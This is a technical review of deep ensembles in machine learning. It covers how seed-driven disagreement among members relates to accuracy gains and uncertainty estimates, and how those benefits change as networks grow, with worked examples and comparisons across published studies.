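# Do Deep Ensembles Lose Their Diversity and Their Benefits as Single Models Grow?

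## What is a deep ensemble, and what is disagreement among its members taken to measure?

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that share one design and one training set and differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. To classify an image, a user runs it through every member and averages their probabilities. The average is usually more accurate than a single member's output. The spread around the average, which the literature calls disagreement or diversity, serves as a warning. When members give different answers to the same input, the system can pass the case to a person, or an engineer can collect more examples like it.

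Both uses need members that differ. Networks have become vastly larger since the method appeared in 2016, and theory and experiments give reason to suspect that large networks trained from different seeds agree more than small ones do. If the disagreement disappears, so does the gain in accuracy, and it becomes hard to tell whether little uncertainty remains or the ensemble has stopped measuring it.

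### The recipe

Ensembles of neural networks predate deep learning. Opitz and Maclin (1999), in *Popular Ensemble Methods*, compared several kinds on 23 data sets. They focused on methods that alter the training data, such as bagging, which trains each member on its own random resample. Their baseline was an ensemble of networks trained on the full data that differed only in their starting weights, and it often did as well as bagging. They cite Krogh and Vedelsby's 1995 proof that an ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus a term for their disagreement. Averaging identical networks therefore gains nothing, and the ideal members are accurate networks that make errors on different inputs.

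Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned the baseline into a method for estimating uncertainty. They train each network with a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is best when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones (the ordinary log loss qualifies). They start M networks from different random weights, shuffle the data differently for each, train them separately, and average their predicted probabilities p₁ to p_M with equal weight:

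q = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

The recommended default in the original recipe was five networks. The recipe also included optional extra training on inputs slightly altered to raise the loss, which later definitions leave out.

Every member is deliberately trained on all the data. Bagging would instead train each member on N examples drawn with replacement from the set of N, which on average include only about 63% of the distinct examples. In their experiments, bagging made the results worse, and random starting weights and random shuffling made the members varied enough without it.

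The ensemble beat Monte Carlo dropout on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Monte Carlo dropout needs less computation because it gets varied predictions from a single network, by switching off random units at test time. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on digits and then tested them on letters, for which no output could be correct. As they added members, the ensemble spread its probability more evenly over the ten digits, as it should, while dropout still gave some letters a near-certain digit label.

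Deep ensembles require no change to the network and almost none to the training procedure, and their members can train in parallel, which largely explains why the method spread. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" of the field, based on several independent benchmarks. They caution that five networks take five times as much compute as one, and that the advantage over other methods narrows once the individual members are well calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

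### Why a different seed is enough

The members of a deep ensemble fit the same examples with the same design and reach similar losses, so it is not obvious that changing the seed should make them differ much. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether the members also learn the same function. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and measured the share of test images that two networks labelled differently. Checkpoints from a single training run (weights saved at different moments) gave largely similar labels. Networks trained from different seeds gave less similar labels, and any two of them disagreed about as much as any other two. Their weight vectors were also almost at right angles to one another.

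They then tried to get the same variety with less computation by perturbing one trained network in four different ways. Some of these perturbations moved the weights a long way, yet the predictions stayed close to those of the original network. The difference was clear on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source than the training data. When the CIFAR-10 networks were given pictures of house numbers, an entropy-based measure of disagreement was 0.384 between networks trained from different random seeds, 0.153 between points on one training run, and 0.034 for the perturbation method that produced the least disagreement. They also varied the starting weights and the data order independently, and found that both add variety but the starting weights add more.

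Fort and colleagues found that the advantage of new seeds over perturbations of one solution grew "the more difficult the problem and the more powerful the network". But they divided disagreement by the error rate before plotting it, and they were comparing seeds with perturbations. The raw disagreement between seeds could therefore have fallen as networks grew, so the result doesn't show that disagreement rises with scale.

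### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Uncertainty about a prediction can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog, collecting other photographs will not resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it, as when the photograph is sharp but the breed hardly occurs in the training set. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the distinction is partly a convention, since the same variation can count as either kind, depending on the class of model and the input features.

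The usual argument for reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty is that all networks that fit the training data give about the same prediction where the data determine the answer, but their predictions vary with the random seed where the data leave it open. Researchers dispute this reading, but the arithmetic that goes with it is exact.

The commonest version uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(k) log p(k), where the sum runs over the classes k. Entropy is zero when all the probability sits on one class and greatest when the classes share it equally. For any ensemble,

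entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information.

People read the left side as total uncertainty, the average member entropy as the aleatoric part and the mutual information as the epistemic part. Mutual information here is the expected drop in uncertainty about the label from learning which member made the prediction. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, treats it as equivalent to disagreement among the members, and it is zero exactly when they all give the same probabilities. (Apart from scaling, it is also the measure behind the three house-number figures of Fort and colleagues.)

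Two extreme cases, each with two classes and two members, illustrate the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If both members assign 0.5 to each class, the averaged prediction is also 0.5 for each, and all of its uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one member is certain of the first class and the other is certain of the second, the averaged prediction is the same, but all of its uncertainty counts as epistemic.

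A second version replaces entropy with a quadratic measure, U(p) = 1 − Σ p(k)², which is the chance that two labels drawn independently from p would differ. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use it because the split then takes a familiar form:

quadratic uncertainty of the averaged prediction = average quadratic uncertainty of the members + variance.

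The variance of the members' probabilities around their mean, summed over the classes, plays the same role as mutual information in the entropy version. It is more useful than mutual information for tracking what happens as networks grow.

### One number for the gain and for the signal

The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast. For each class, take the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the squares. Lower is better. Expanding the squares gives

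Brier score = Σ p(k)² − 2 p(true class) + 1.

Now compare the average score of the members with the score of the ensemble. The middle term is linear in p, so it is the same whether one averages before scoring or after, and it cancels. What remains is the average of the members' Σ p(k)² minus the ensemble's Σ q(k)², and that is the variance. Hence

average member's Brier score − ensemble's Brier score = variance.

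In Equation 6, Abe and colleagues write this identity with the sign reversed, which would mean that averaging makes the score worse. The derivation in their appendix ends with the correct sign.

A small example illustrates both identities. In a two-class problem, two members assign the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, so the ensemble assigns it 0.7.

| | Probability of true class | Quadratic uncertainty | Brier score | Entropy (bits) |
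|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.469 |
| Second member | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| Average of the two rows above | | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.735 |
| Ensemble | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.881 |
| Change due to averaging | | +0.08 | −0.08 | +0.147 |

Each member is 0.2 away from the mean on each of the two classes, so the variance, summed over the classes, is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The ensemble's quadratic uncertainty, 0.42, is the members' average uncertainty, 0.34, plus this variance. Averaging the members' predictions also lowers the Brier score by 0.08, from 0.26 to 0.18. The variance is therefore both the gain from averaging and the supposed epistemic uncertainty, so if disagreement shrinks as networks grow, both must shrink.

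The 0.08 gain does not depend on which class is true. If the other class had been true, the members would have averaged 1.06 and the ensemble would have scored 0.98, which is the same gain. With log loss, the gain does depend on the true class, and in this example it is 0.04 in one case and 0.29 in the other (in natural logarithms). Averaging the predictions can never make log loss worse than the members' average, but it can make the error rate worse than the members' average.

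The identity also explains why five networks are usually enough. The *seed variance* is the variance over all possible seeds with the training data held fixed. The variance among the members of an ensemble of size M is on average 1 − 1/M of the seed variance, or half with two members, 80% with five and 90% with ten. The ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues follow this rule closely. They divide the Brier score by the number of classes; without that division, the score is 0.317 for one network, 0.294 for two, 0.280 for five and 0.275 for ten. Dividing the drops of 0.023, 0.037 and 0.042 by the corresponding fractions gives a seed variance of about 0.046 each time. Adding more networks would therefore lower the score to about 0.27 at best.

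### Better than what?

The identity compares an ensemble only with the average of its members. In the table, the first member's score of 0.02 is much better than the ensemble's 0.18. Members trained from different seeds tend to be about equally good over a whole test set, so the difference between the average member and the best one seldom matters there, but it can matter on a single input.

An ensemble can also be compared with one larger network, for instance four networks of a given size against a single network with four times as many parameters as each. No mathematical identity determines which performs better, because that depends on how much a single network improves as it grows, which has to be measured by experiment. Abe and colleagues found that a suitably larger network can match an ensemble.

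People often confuse comparing an ensemble with its average member and comparing it with a larger single network. An ensemble outperforms its average member almost by definition, provided the members disagree at all. It may not outperform a larger network, even if its members disagree a good deal. If they hardly disagree, the ensemble gains little over any of them, regardless of how it compares with a larger network.

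### Bias, data variance and seed variance

The 0.27 that more seeds cannot remove has its own parts. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, set out the accounting for squared error. Imagine repeating the whole experiment many times, with a fresh training set of the same size and a fresh seed each time. The expected error is then the sum of noise in the labels, bias and variance. *Bias* is the error left after averaging over all seeds and all training sets, so it captures what this design and training procedure get wrong systematically. The variance divides further:

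total variance = average over training sets of the variance across seeds + variance across training sets of the seed-averaged prediction.

The first term is the seed variance, averaged over possible training sets. The second is the *data variance*, which is how much the prediction of an infinitely large ensemble would vary across those training sets. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) divides the total differently, with a separate term for variation that neither the data nor the starting weights explain alone. The formula of Neal and colleagues counts that variation as seed variance.

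The members of a deep ensemble share a training set and differ only in their random seed, so their disagreement does not directly measure how predictions would change with a different training sample. Yet a shortage of data is the textbook source of epistemic uncertainty, and variance across training samples would seem the more natural way to measure it. Disagreement doesn't measure bias either, because an error that every member makes in the same way adds nothing to the variance, however large the error.

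To measure how much the ensemble misses, Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, reweighted the training examples at random to imitate fresh samples and trained an ensemble on each reweighted set. They then split the resulting mutual information into a part due to seeds and a part due to data. They used two image benchmarks, a set of 900 skin-lesion photographs, and a collection of news articles. The data part was smaller than the seed part on all four, ranging from 0.21 times its size on CIFAR-10 to 0.55 times on the skin lesions. An ordinary deep ensemble gave estimates between 83% and 94% as large as the seed part. They conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger share of epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) reports much the same pattern but draws the opposite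 conclusion, that the ensemble's figure leaves out part of the uncertainty that more data could reduce.

The measurements hardly conflict, and the favourable reading depends on two conditions. Jain and Bates's proof for their measure assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true probabilities, which excludes one source of bias. The networks they trained were also small (their text model had 14.5 million parameters), and the arithmetic does not require the ratio of data variance to seed variance to stay fixed as networks grow.

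## Can one larger network match an ensemble of smaller ones?

A single network can match an ensemble if it is large enough. When both use the same amount of compute, the evidence mostly favours ensembles, provided that their members are not too small. Both comparisons bear on how much ensemble members disagree as they grow. If enlarging one network corrects the same errors as averaging several, an ensemble of large networks has fewer errors left to correct.

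### Four networks against one wide one

Abe and colleagues put the question in its current form. They collected 137 CIFAR-10 networks of 32 designs and 78 ImageNet networks of 78 designs, all trained by other groups. They also added five networks with different random seeds for each of ten CIFAR-10 designs and three ImageNet designs, so that they could build deep ensembles.

Their most direct comparison was between the average of four ResNet-18s (18-layer convolutional networks) and one WideResNet-18-4, which has the same depth but wider layers. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected in the same way and on which CIFAR-10 networks do worse. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also nearly identical, at 94.26% for the ensemble and 94.28% for the wide network.

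Even with equal averages, the ensemble and the wide network could improve on different images. Abe and colleagues therefore measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18 for every image. The two sets of gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. An ensemble of VGG-11s, an older design, also improved on much the same images as the wide network. As a control, they compared ensembles with other ensembles and single networks with other single networks. A statistical test found no significant difference between these pairs and those that matched an ensemble with a single network.

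An ensemble's gain in Brier score over its average member equals the variance among the members, so they concluded that the members' disagreement on an image estimates how much a larger network would improve on it.

### Disagreement on unfamiliar data

Members do disagree more on out-of-distribution images, as the epistemic reading of disagreement predicts. But each member also becomes less certain on its own, and the rise in disagreement might merely accompany that. Abe and colleagues separated the two in three steps:

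1. For every test image, they calculated the average quadratic uncertainty of an ensemble's five members and the variance among them.
2. They did this both for in-distribution images and for images from a different source.
3. They fitted a curve to each set that gives the expected variance at each level of average member uncertainty, and compared the curves.

The two curves nearly coincided, whereas the out-of-distribution curve would lie above the other if disagreement carried its own information about unfamiliar data. The gap was about 1% in the main examples, and in most other combinations of design and data set it was either a few per cent or statistically insignificant. The exceptions, such as a DenseNet-169 ensemble on images with heavy artificial noise, followed no consistent pattern.

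Abe and colleagues ran the same test on a Gaussian process, which permits exact Bayesian calculation. On a toy problem, its epistemic variance was much higher outside the range of the training data, even at the same level of noise. Deep ensembles lack this property. Once a user knows how unsure the members are on average, the members' disagreement adds little information about whether the data are unfamiliar. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in using deep ensembles to tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

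### Effective robustness

Networks that are more accurate on their own test set are usually more accurate on shifted data as well, and a plot of one accuracy against the other is close to a straight line. A model has *effective robustness*, a term from earlier work by Taori and others, if it does better on the shifted data than this line predicts.

Abe and colleagues plotted the error rates of single networks and ensembles on ImageNet against their error rates on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the same classes. Both groups fell on the same straight line, which accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each. The result was the same for log loss and the Brier score. Ensembles that mixed different designs did no better, nor did substitutes that need less computation, such as Monte Carlo dropout. An ensemble improves accuracy on shifted data, but only as much as one would expect of any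 network with the same in-distribution accuracy.

The evidence on calibration is weaker. On ImageNet, a fitted line explained only about a tenth of the variation in calibration error, so it means little that ensembles do not depart from it. By another common measure of calibration, the CIFAR-10 ensembles did have some effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1.

### How much larger is the larger network?

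None of these results requires the wide network to be the same size as the ensemble, and it was probably larger. Abe and colleagues give no parameter counts and describe the network only as "a WideResNet 18 with width 4". Most of its weights connect the units of one layer to the units of the next, so making every layer four times as wide multiplies the number of weights by about sixteen. If the 4 means four times the width of a ResNet-18, the wide network had about sixteen times as many weights as one ensemble member and about four times as many as the whole ensemble.

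Their appendix also lists a WideResNet-18-2. On the same reading, it has about four times the weights of a ResNet-18, or about as many as an ensemble of four. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.93%, compared with 94.26% for the ensemble. The gap is small (two tables in the same appendix give accuracies for a VGG-11 ensemble that differ by almost as much), but the result doesn't support the idea that one network does better with the same number of weights.

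Abe and colleagues claim that a suitably chosen single network can do what an ensemble does, and this claim still holds as stated. They acknowledge that the choice may depend on a budget. Their other two tests do not depend on equal size, since one involves only ensembles and the other compares models with equal in-distribution performance. But these results do not imply that someone with enough memory for four networks should train one big network instead.

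### Equal memory

Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, divided a fixed total number of parameters among different numbers of networks. For each parameter budget, they trained one network, then two half the size, four a quarter of the size, and so on, changing only the width. They used two convolutional designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), and a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on German-to-English translation.

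A standard WideResNet-28-10 has 36.8 million parameters. On CIFAR-100, the best use of that budget was sixteen networks, each a quarter as wide, which together reached 82.52% accuracy against 80.60% for the single network. Splitting the budget helped for every combination of network design and data set, except at the few smallest budgets. It also lowered the image classifiers' log loss after calibration, so the advantage extends to in-distribution uncertainty estimates.

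A large network might do worse than an ensemble of smaller ones only because it needs stronger regularization (measures against overfitting). Chirkova and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with training settings tuned separately for each network size. For the image networks, tuning shifted the best split towards fewer and larger members, but the ensembles' advantage remained. They tuned the settings for single networks and reused them in the ensembles, which if anything favoured the single network.

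The ensemble's advantage arises because accuracy levels off as a network widens. At eight times the standard budget, halving a network's size barely reduces its accuracy, and averaging the predictions of two half-size networks still improves accuracy. At a very small budget, halving the network lowers accuracy by more than averaging can recover.

*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this, but both results can be true because one fixes the total number of hidden units and the other fixes the number of weights. The paper studies random-feature models, networks whose hidden units stay fixed at random while only the last layer learns. It proves that no ensemble of these models beats one large model if the total number of hidden units is fixed and the regularization is well tuned. Each hidden unit in these models has one trained weight,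 so fixing the number of units also fixes the number of trained weights. The two counts can differ in ordinary networks, and the sixteen narrow networks of Chirkova and colleagues have the same number of weights as the wide one but four times as many units in total.

Experimental results are mixed. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) reports that deep ensembles and larger single networks perform about equally well with the same number of parameters, and offers a theorem that would explain this result.

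### Equal computation

A user who pays for every prediction may care more about arithmetic operations than about memory. *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared accuracy per operation. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of eight narrow networks matched the accuracy of one network four times as wide, with about half the operations. The ImageNet experiments used EfficientNets, a family of networks numbered from B0 upwards and highly optimized for accuracy at a given amount of computation. Ensembles of B0s did much worse than a B1 for the computation they used, but two B3s beat one B4 with fewer operations. Kondratyuk and colleagues left out specialized data augmentation to observe overfitting better, and this omission may have handicapped the larger networks.

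In *Wisdom of Committees*, Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) found the same crossover. Ensembles needed less computation to match the accuracy of the largest EfficientNets and ResNets, but single networks needed less among the small MobileNetV2 models, which suit devices with little computing power. Their explanation is that the error of small networks comes mainly from bias, which averaging cannot remove, while the error of large ones comes mainly from variance. Variance can become the main source of error even as it shrinks, as long as bias shrinks faster, so the crossover does not mean that larger networks disagree more.

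| Study | Ensemble | Single network | Accuracy (ensemble, single) | Cost of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abe and colleagues | 4 ResNet-18s | WideResNet-18-4 | 94.26%, 94.28% | probably about a quarter of the weights |
| Chirkova and colleagues | 16 WideResNet-28s of quarter width | WideResNet-28-10 | 82.52%, 80.60% | the same number of weights |
| Kondratyuk and colleagues | 8 WideResNet-16-2s | WideResNet-16-8 | 95%, 95% | 80 million operations against 150 million |
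| Wang and colleagues | 2 EfficientNet-B5s | EfficientNet-B7 | equal | 20.5 billion operations against 37 billion |

On this view, Abe and colleagues' comparison fits the others, because the ensemble matched the single network's performance and was probably smaller.

### Uncertainty at equal computation

Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, extended the comparison from accuracy to uncertainty. Among other tasks, they tested selective classification, in which a system answers only when it is confident enough and passes the other cases on. They measured coverage at 5% risk, the share of ImageNet photographs a system can answer while keeping the error rate among its answers at 5%. Ensembles of two networks had slightly lower coverage than single networks using the same compute when compute was low, and higher coverage when it was high.

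They then reduced the cost of the ensemble with a cascade, which runs the second network only when it is likely to change the decision:

1. The first network classifies the image and gives an uncertainty score.
2. If the score is well below the threshold for answering, the system answers. If it is well above, the system declines.
3. If the score is close to the threshold, the second network runs too, and the system decides from the average of both.

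They set the window to capture 20% of images, so average computation rises by only a fifth. For a ResNet-50, coverage at 5% risk was 54.2% with one network, 57.5% with two and 57.0% with the cascade. In the EfficientNet family, a cascade of two B2s matched the coverage of a single B4 with less than 30% of the operations. The cascade reduces computation only at inference, because the user must still train and store both networks.

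Xia and Bouganis also tested whether the networks could reject pictures outside the ImageNet classes. Enlarging a single network did not reliably help. Larger EfficientNets, for example, were not always better at rejecting photographs of plants. Adding a second network of the same size consistently reduced the errors.

This does not contradict the results on effective robustness, which concern classification error on images that do have a correct class. It is also weak evidence that disagreement is a useful signal, because the score Xia and Bouganis used for this task was the average of the members' own uncertainty scores and did not measure how much the members differed. Averaging makes such a score less noisy even if disagreement does not help as a warning.

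### Do both methods work in the same way?

Wang and Wang (2025) argue in *Agree to Disagree* that a larger network and an ensemble reach the same score for different reasons. They trained 3,000 networks, with 100 seeds for each combination of two designs, five widths and three image data sets, whereas earlier studies had mostly relied on a handful of seeds.

Wang and Wang reject the usual explanation of why ensembles work, which rests on the ensemble's gain over its average member. They call this gain the Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality, which ensures that it is never negative for a convex loss. For the Brier score, the gap is the variance. Wang and Wang object that the average loss has no practical meaning. They argue that an ensemble is worth having only if it beats every member, which Jensen's inequality does not guarantee.

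Wang and Wang instead propose a regularity they call *distributional equivalence*. Networks trained from different seeds give different probabilities to the true class of an individual test image, but the distribution of these probabilities over all test images is almost the same. Wang and Wang compared all 4,950 pairs among 100 networks, and a standard statistical test on 1,000 images almost never found a difference between two networks' distributions. They derive from this regularity that an ensemble beats its best member over the test set as a whole.

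To illustrate the argument, suppose three networks classify three images with complete confidence. Each network misclassifies one image, and no two networks misclassify the same one. The table gives the probability p of the true class. The loss is (1 − p)², the version of the Brier score that Wang and Wang use.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
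| Second network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Third network | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ensemble | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 |

On each image two of the networks do better than the ensemble, yet over all three images the ensemble beats every network by 2/9.

The example also shows why the objection is weak. The Jensen gap and the variance on each image are also 2/9. Wang and Wang prove in their appendix that networks with the same distribution of probabilities must have the same average loss. The average member is then as good as the best one, and the ensemble's gain over either is the Jensen gap.

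Their proof that the ensemble always beats its best member applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction at one step. The theorem is still true, and a correct proof applies the inequality to each image and then uses the fact that all members have the same loss. Their formula for an ensemble of M networks, which adds the variance divided by M to the loss of an infinitely large ensemble, also follows from the identity they dismiss. They are right that Jensen's inequality alone cannot explain why an ensemble beats its best member. Distributional equivalence supplies the missing part of the explanation, but the size of the gain is still the Jensen gap.

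Their case for two separate mechanisms is stronger and rests on the average probability that a network gives to the true class. Averaging several networks cannot change this number, because the ensemble's value is the mean of the members' values. Widening a network raised it on all three data sets. Removing seed variance alone would have left it unchanged, so widening must improve the average prediction across seeds. This result does not show whether widening also reduces seed variance.

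Wang and Wang also offer a simpler explanation for the correlation between the two kinds of gain. Both gains are measured against the same baseline network, so almost any other predictor looks better on an image that this network happens to get wrong. They found the same positive trend when they repeated the image-by-image comparison with a second small network in place of the large one.

A shared baseline can produce a high correlation by itself. If three random quantities are independent and have the same variance, subtracting one from each of the other two gives two differences with a correlation of 0.5. If the other two have a quarter of the baseline's variance, as the average of four independent networks would, the correlation is 0.8. The values of 0.81 and 0.76 that Abe and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that an ensemble and a wide network correct the same errors for the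 same reason. Their like-for-like controls do not resolve this, because those pairs also share a baseline.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, consider ordinary deep ensembles a poor fit for larger vision models, because a second copy doubles the computation for a model that may already be near the limit of what a user can run, and copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tend to be too alike. They instead paired a large network with a much smaller one of a different design. One pair combines a ConvNeXt-Base, with 89 million parameters and 84.1% accuracy on ImageNet, with a network that has 9 million parameters and 79.7% accuracy.

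The pair's prediction is a weighted sum of the two networks' raw scores, with weights fitted on held-out data. Across five image benchmarks and four large networks, adding a smaller network that increased computation by 10–20% improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates. The fitted weights were essential because a very unequal pair could do worse than the large network alone when weighted equally. The large network evidently still makes errors that a much weaker one can help correct. But the two networks differ in design as well as in seed, so we can infer little from the gain about how much two large networks of the same design would disagree.

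Some results for language models favour ensembles more strongly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that an ensemble can reach a lower loss than a single model of any size when training data are limited. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) predicts that, beyond some scale, using more members will beat using one larger model with the same total parameters or training compute, if the fitted trends continue.

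The outcome can also depend on the range of sizes compared. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), ensembles beat single models at large budgets when model width was capped. When the cap was sixteen times higher, the widest single model beat ensembles of up to 32 models of the original maximum width. An ensemble of the widest models did better still.

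## Does ensembling help less as the members get larger?

Ensembling helps less in absolute terms once the members pass a certain size. Larger networks make fewer errors, so the gain from averaging must eventually shrink even if an ensemble keeps removing the same share of them. Experiments on image classifiers support the stronger claim that this share also shrinks, at least for networks large enough to fit all their training data. Recent measurements on language models suggest the opposite, although the answer depends on how one treats the loss that no model could remove.

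### Absolute and relative gains

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, give the clearest account of the relative gain. Their ensembles vote: each member names one class, and the most common answer wins. They define two quantities:

improvement rate = (average member's error rate − ensemble's error rate) / average member's error rate

disagreement-error ratio = disagreement rate / average member's error rate

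The disagreement rate is the chance that two members drawn at random, with replacement, label a test example differently. Theisen and colleagues divide by the error rate because the difference in error between members and ensemble is small on any easy task, however well the ensemble works.

Suppose that five members sort 1,000 test examples into two classes. The table compares small members with two possible sets of large ones.

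| | Small members | Large members, same pattern of errors | Large members, more shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples that one member gets wrong | 300 | 60 | 40 |
| Examples that two get wrong | 200 | 40 | 15 |
| Examples that three get wrong | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Examples that all five get wrong | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Average member's error rate | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Ensemble's error rate | 8% | 1.6% | 3% |
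| Absolute gain (percentage points) | 12 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Disagreement rate | 21.6% | 4.32% | 2.48% |
| Improvement rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Disagreement-error ratio | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.62 |

The absolute gain is smaller in both large ensembles. In the middle column it is smaller only because errors are rarer, and voting still removes 60% of them. In the last column voting removes only 25%, because the members tend to fail on the same examples.

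With two classes, two members disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the ratio equals 2 × (1 − s), where s is the chance that a randomly drawn member repeats another's error. A ratio of 1 means that members share half their errors. In the table, s is 46% for the small members and 69% for the large ones in the last column.

### From disagreement to improvement

Voting can do harm. If 51% of the members all misclassify the same examples and the other 49% are always right, the ensemble makes almost twice as many errors as its average member. Theisen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call *competence*. Let W be the share of members that misclassify a given example. An ensemble is competent if, for every t between 0 and 1/2,

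P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t).

Competence requires, roughly, that narrowly correct majority votes be at least as common as narrowly wrong ones. With five members, for instance, there must be at least as many examples that exactly two members get wrong as examples that exactly three get wrong. All three ensembles in the table are competent.

Theisen and colleagues prove that a competent ensemble never has a higher error rate than its average member. They also prove that, with K classes,

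ratio ≥ improvement rate ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) × ratio − (3K − 4)/K.

For two classes, the theorem's bound becomes ratio − 1 ≤ improvement rate ≤ ratio. The improvement rate of the small members must therefore be between 0.08 and 1.08, and it is 0.60.

The argument for two classes is short:

1. Voting can correct a member only where that member differs from the majority. A random member differs from the majority no more often than it differs from another random member, so the gain cannot exceed the disagreement rate. Dividing by the average error rate gives the upper bound.
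2. In a competent ensemble, the majority errs at most twice as often as two randomly drawn members err together.
3. Two members err together at a rate equal to the average error rate minus half the disagreement rate. The ensemble's error rate is therefore at most twice the average error rate minus the disagreement rate, which rearranges into the lower bound.

These bounds are wide. With ten classes, the lower bound is positive only when the ratio exceeds about 1.44, and the upper bound allows an ensemble with a ratio of 0.9 to remove up to 90% of its members' errors. Theisen and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 as the threshold between ensembles that help a lot and those that help little, but the support for that threshold comes mostly from their experiments. The correlation between the ratio and the improvement rate was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the other two.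 The slope of this relationship varied with the kind of model, which the theorem does not explain.

### When members fit all the training data

In their main test of deep ensembles, they trained groups of five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 over a range of widths and batch sizes (the number of examples processed between weight updates). In every ensemble with a ratio below 1, the networks had reached zero training error. The ratio was high where networks could only just fit the data. Beyond that point it dropped, in places sharply, and the improvement rate dropped with it.

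Random-feature models behaved the same way on handwritten digits, thyroid records and chemical toxicity data. As the number of features grew, both measures rose until the models could only just fit their training data, then fell. With enough features, the ratio went below 1. Each of these models trained on its own resample of the data, so their disagreement includes some variation that a deep ensemble would not show.

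Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, were the exception. Both measures rose as the trees were allowed more leaves, then stayed level once the trees fitted their training data, because a tree stops splitting when each leaf contains examples of only one class. This exception is weak evidence about very large models, since a tree cannot grow past the point at which networks begin to lose their relative gain.

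Where the drop comes depends on more than size. In the ResNet experiments, batch size also affected whether a network of a given width reached zero training error. Theisen and colleagues examined Bayesian ensembles, whose members are random samples from a distribution over plausible weights. These ensembles did not fit all their training data, and they had ratios above 1 and large improvement rates on both CIFAR-10 and film reviews.

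The language models in the study were 25 copies of BERT, each pretrained separately and then fine-tuned on seven small language-understanding tasks. On every task, the ratio was below 1 and the improvement was small. This fits the pattern, but all the copies were the same size, so the result is not evidence of a trend with size. The ensembles also slightly violated the competence condition on two of the tasks.

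### Forcing the members apart

If large members share too many errors, an obvious remedy is to train them to disagree. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 574 ensembles, most with four members, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a reduced version of ImageNet. They added a term to the usual loss to either reward or penalize disagreement, using four measures of disagreement and a range of strengths. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10.

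| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding disagreement | 73% of 86 ensembles improved | 61% of 134 got worse, 29% did not change significantly |
| Penalizing disagreement | 56% of 82 got worse, 40% did not change, 4% improved | 74% of 149 did as well or better |

Rewarding or penalizing disagreement clearly affects small and large networks differently, although the exact percentages depend on the strengths tested. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18s reached 71.49% accuracy. A moderate reward for disagreement lowered this to 71.10%, and a strong one to 70.16%. A mild penalty for disagreement gave 71.37%.

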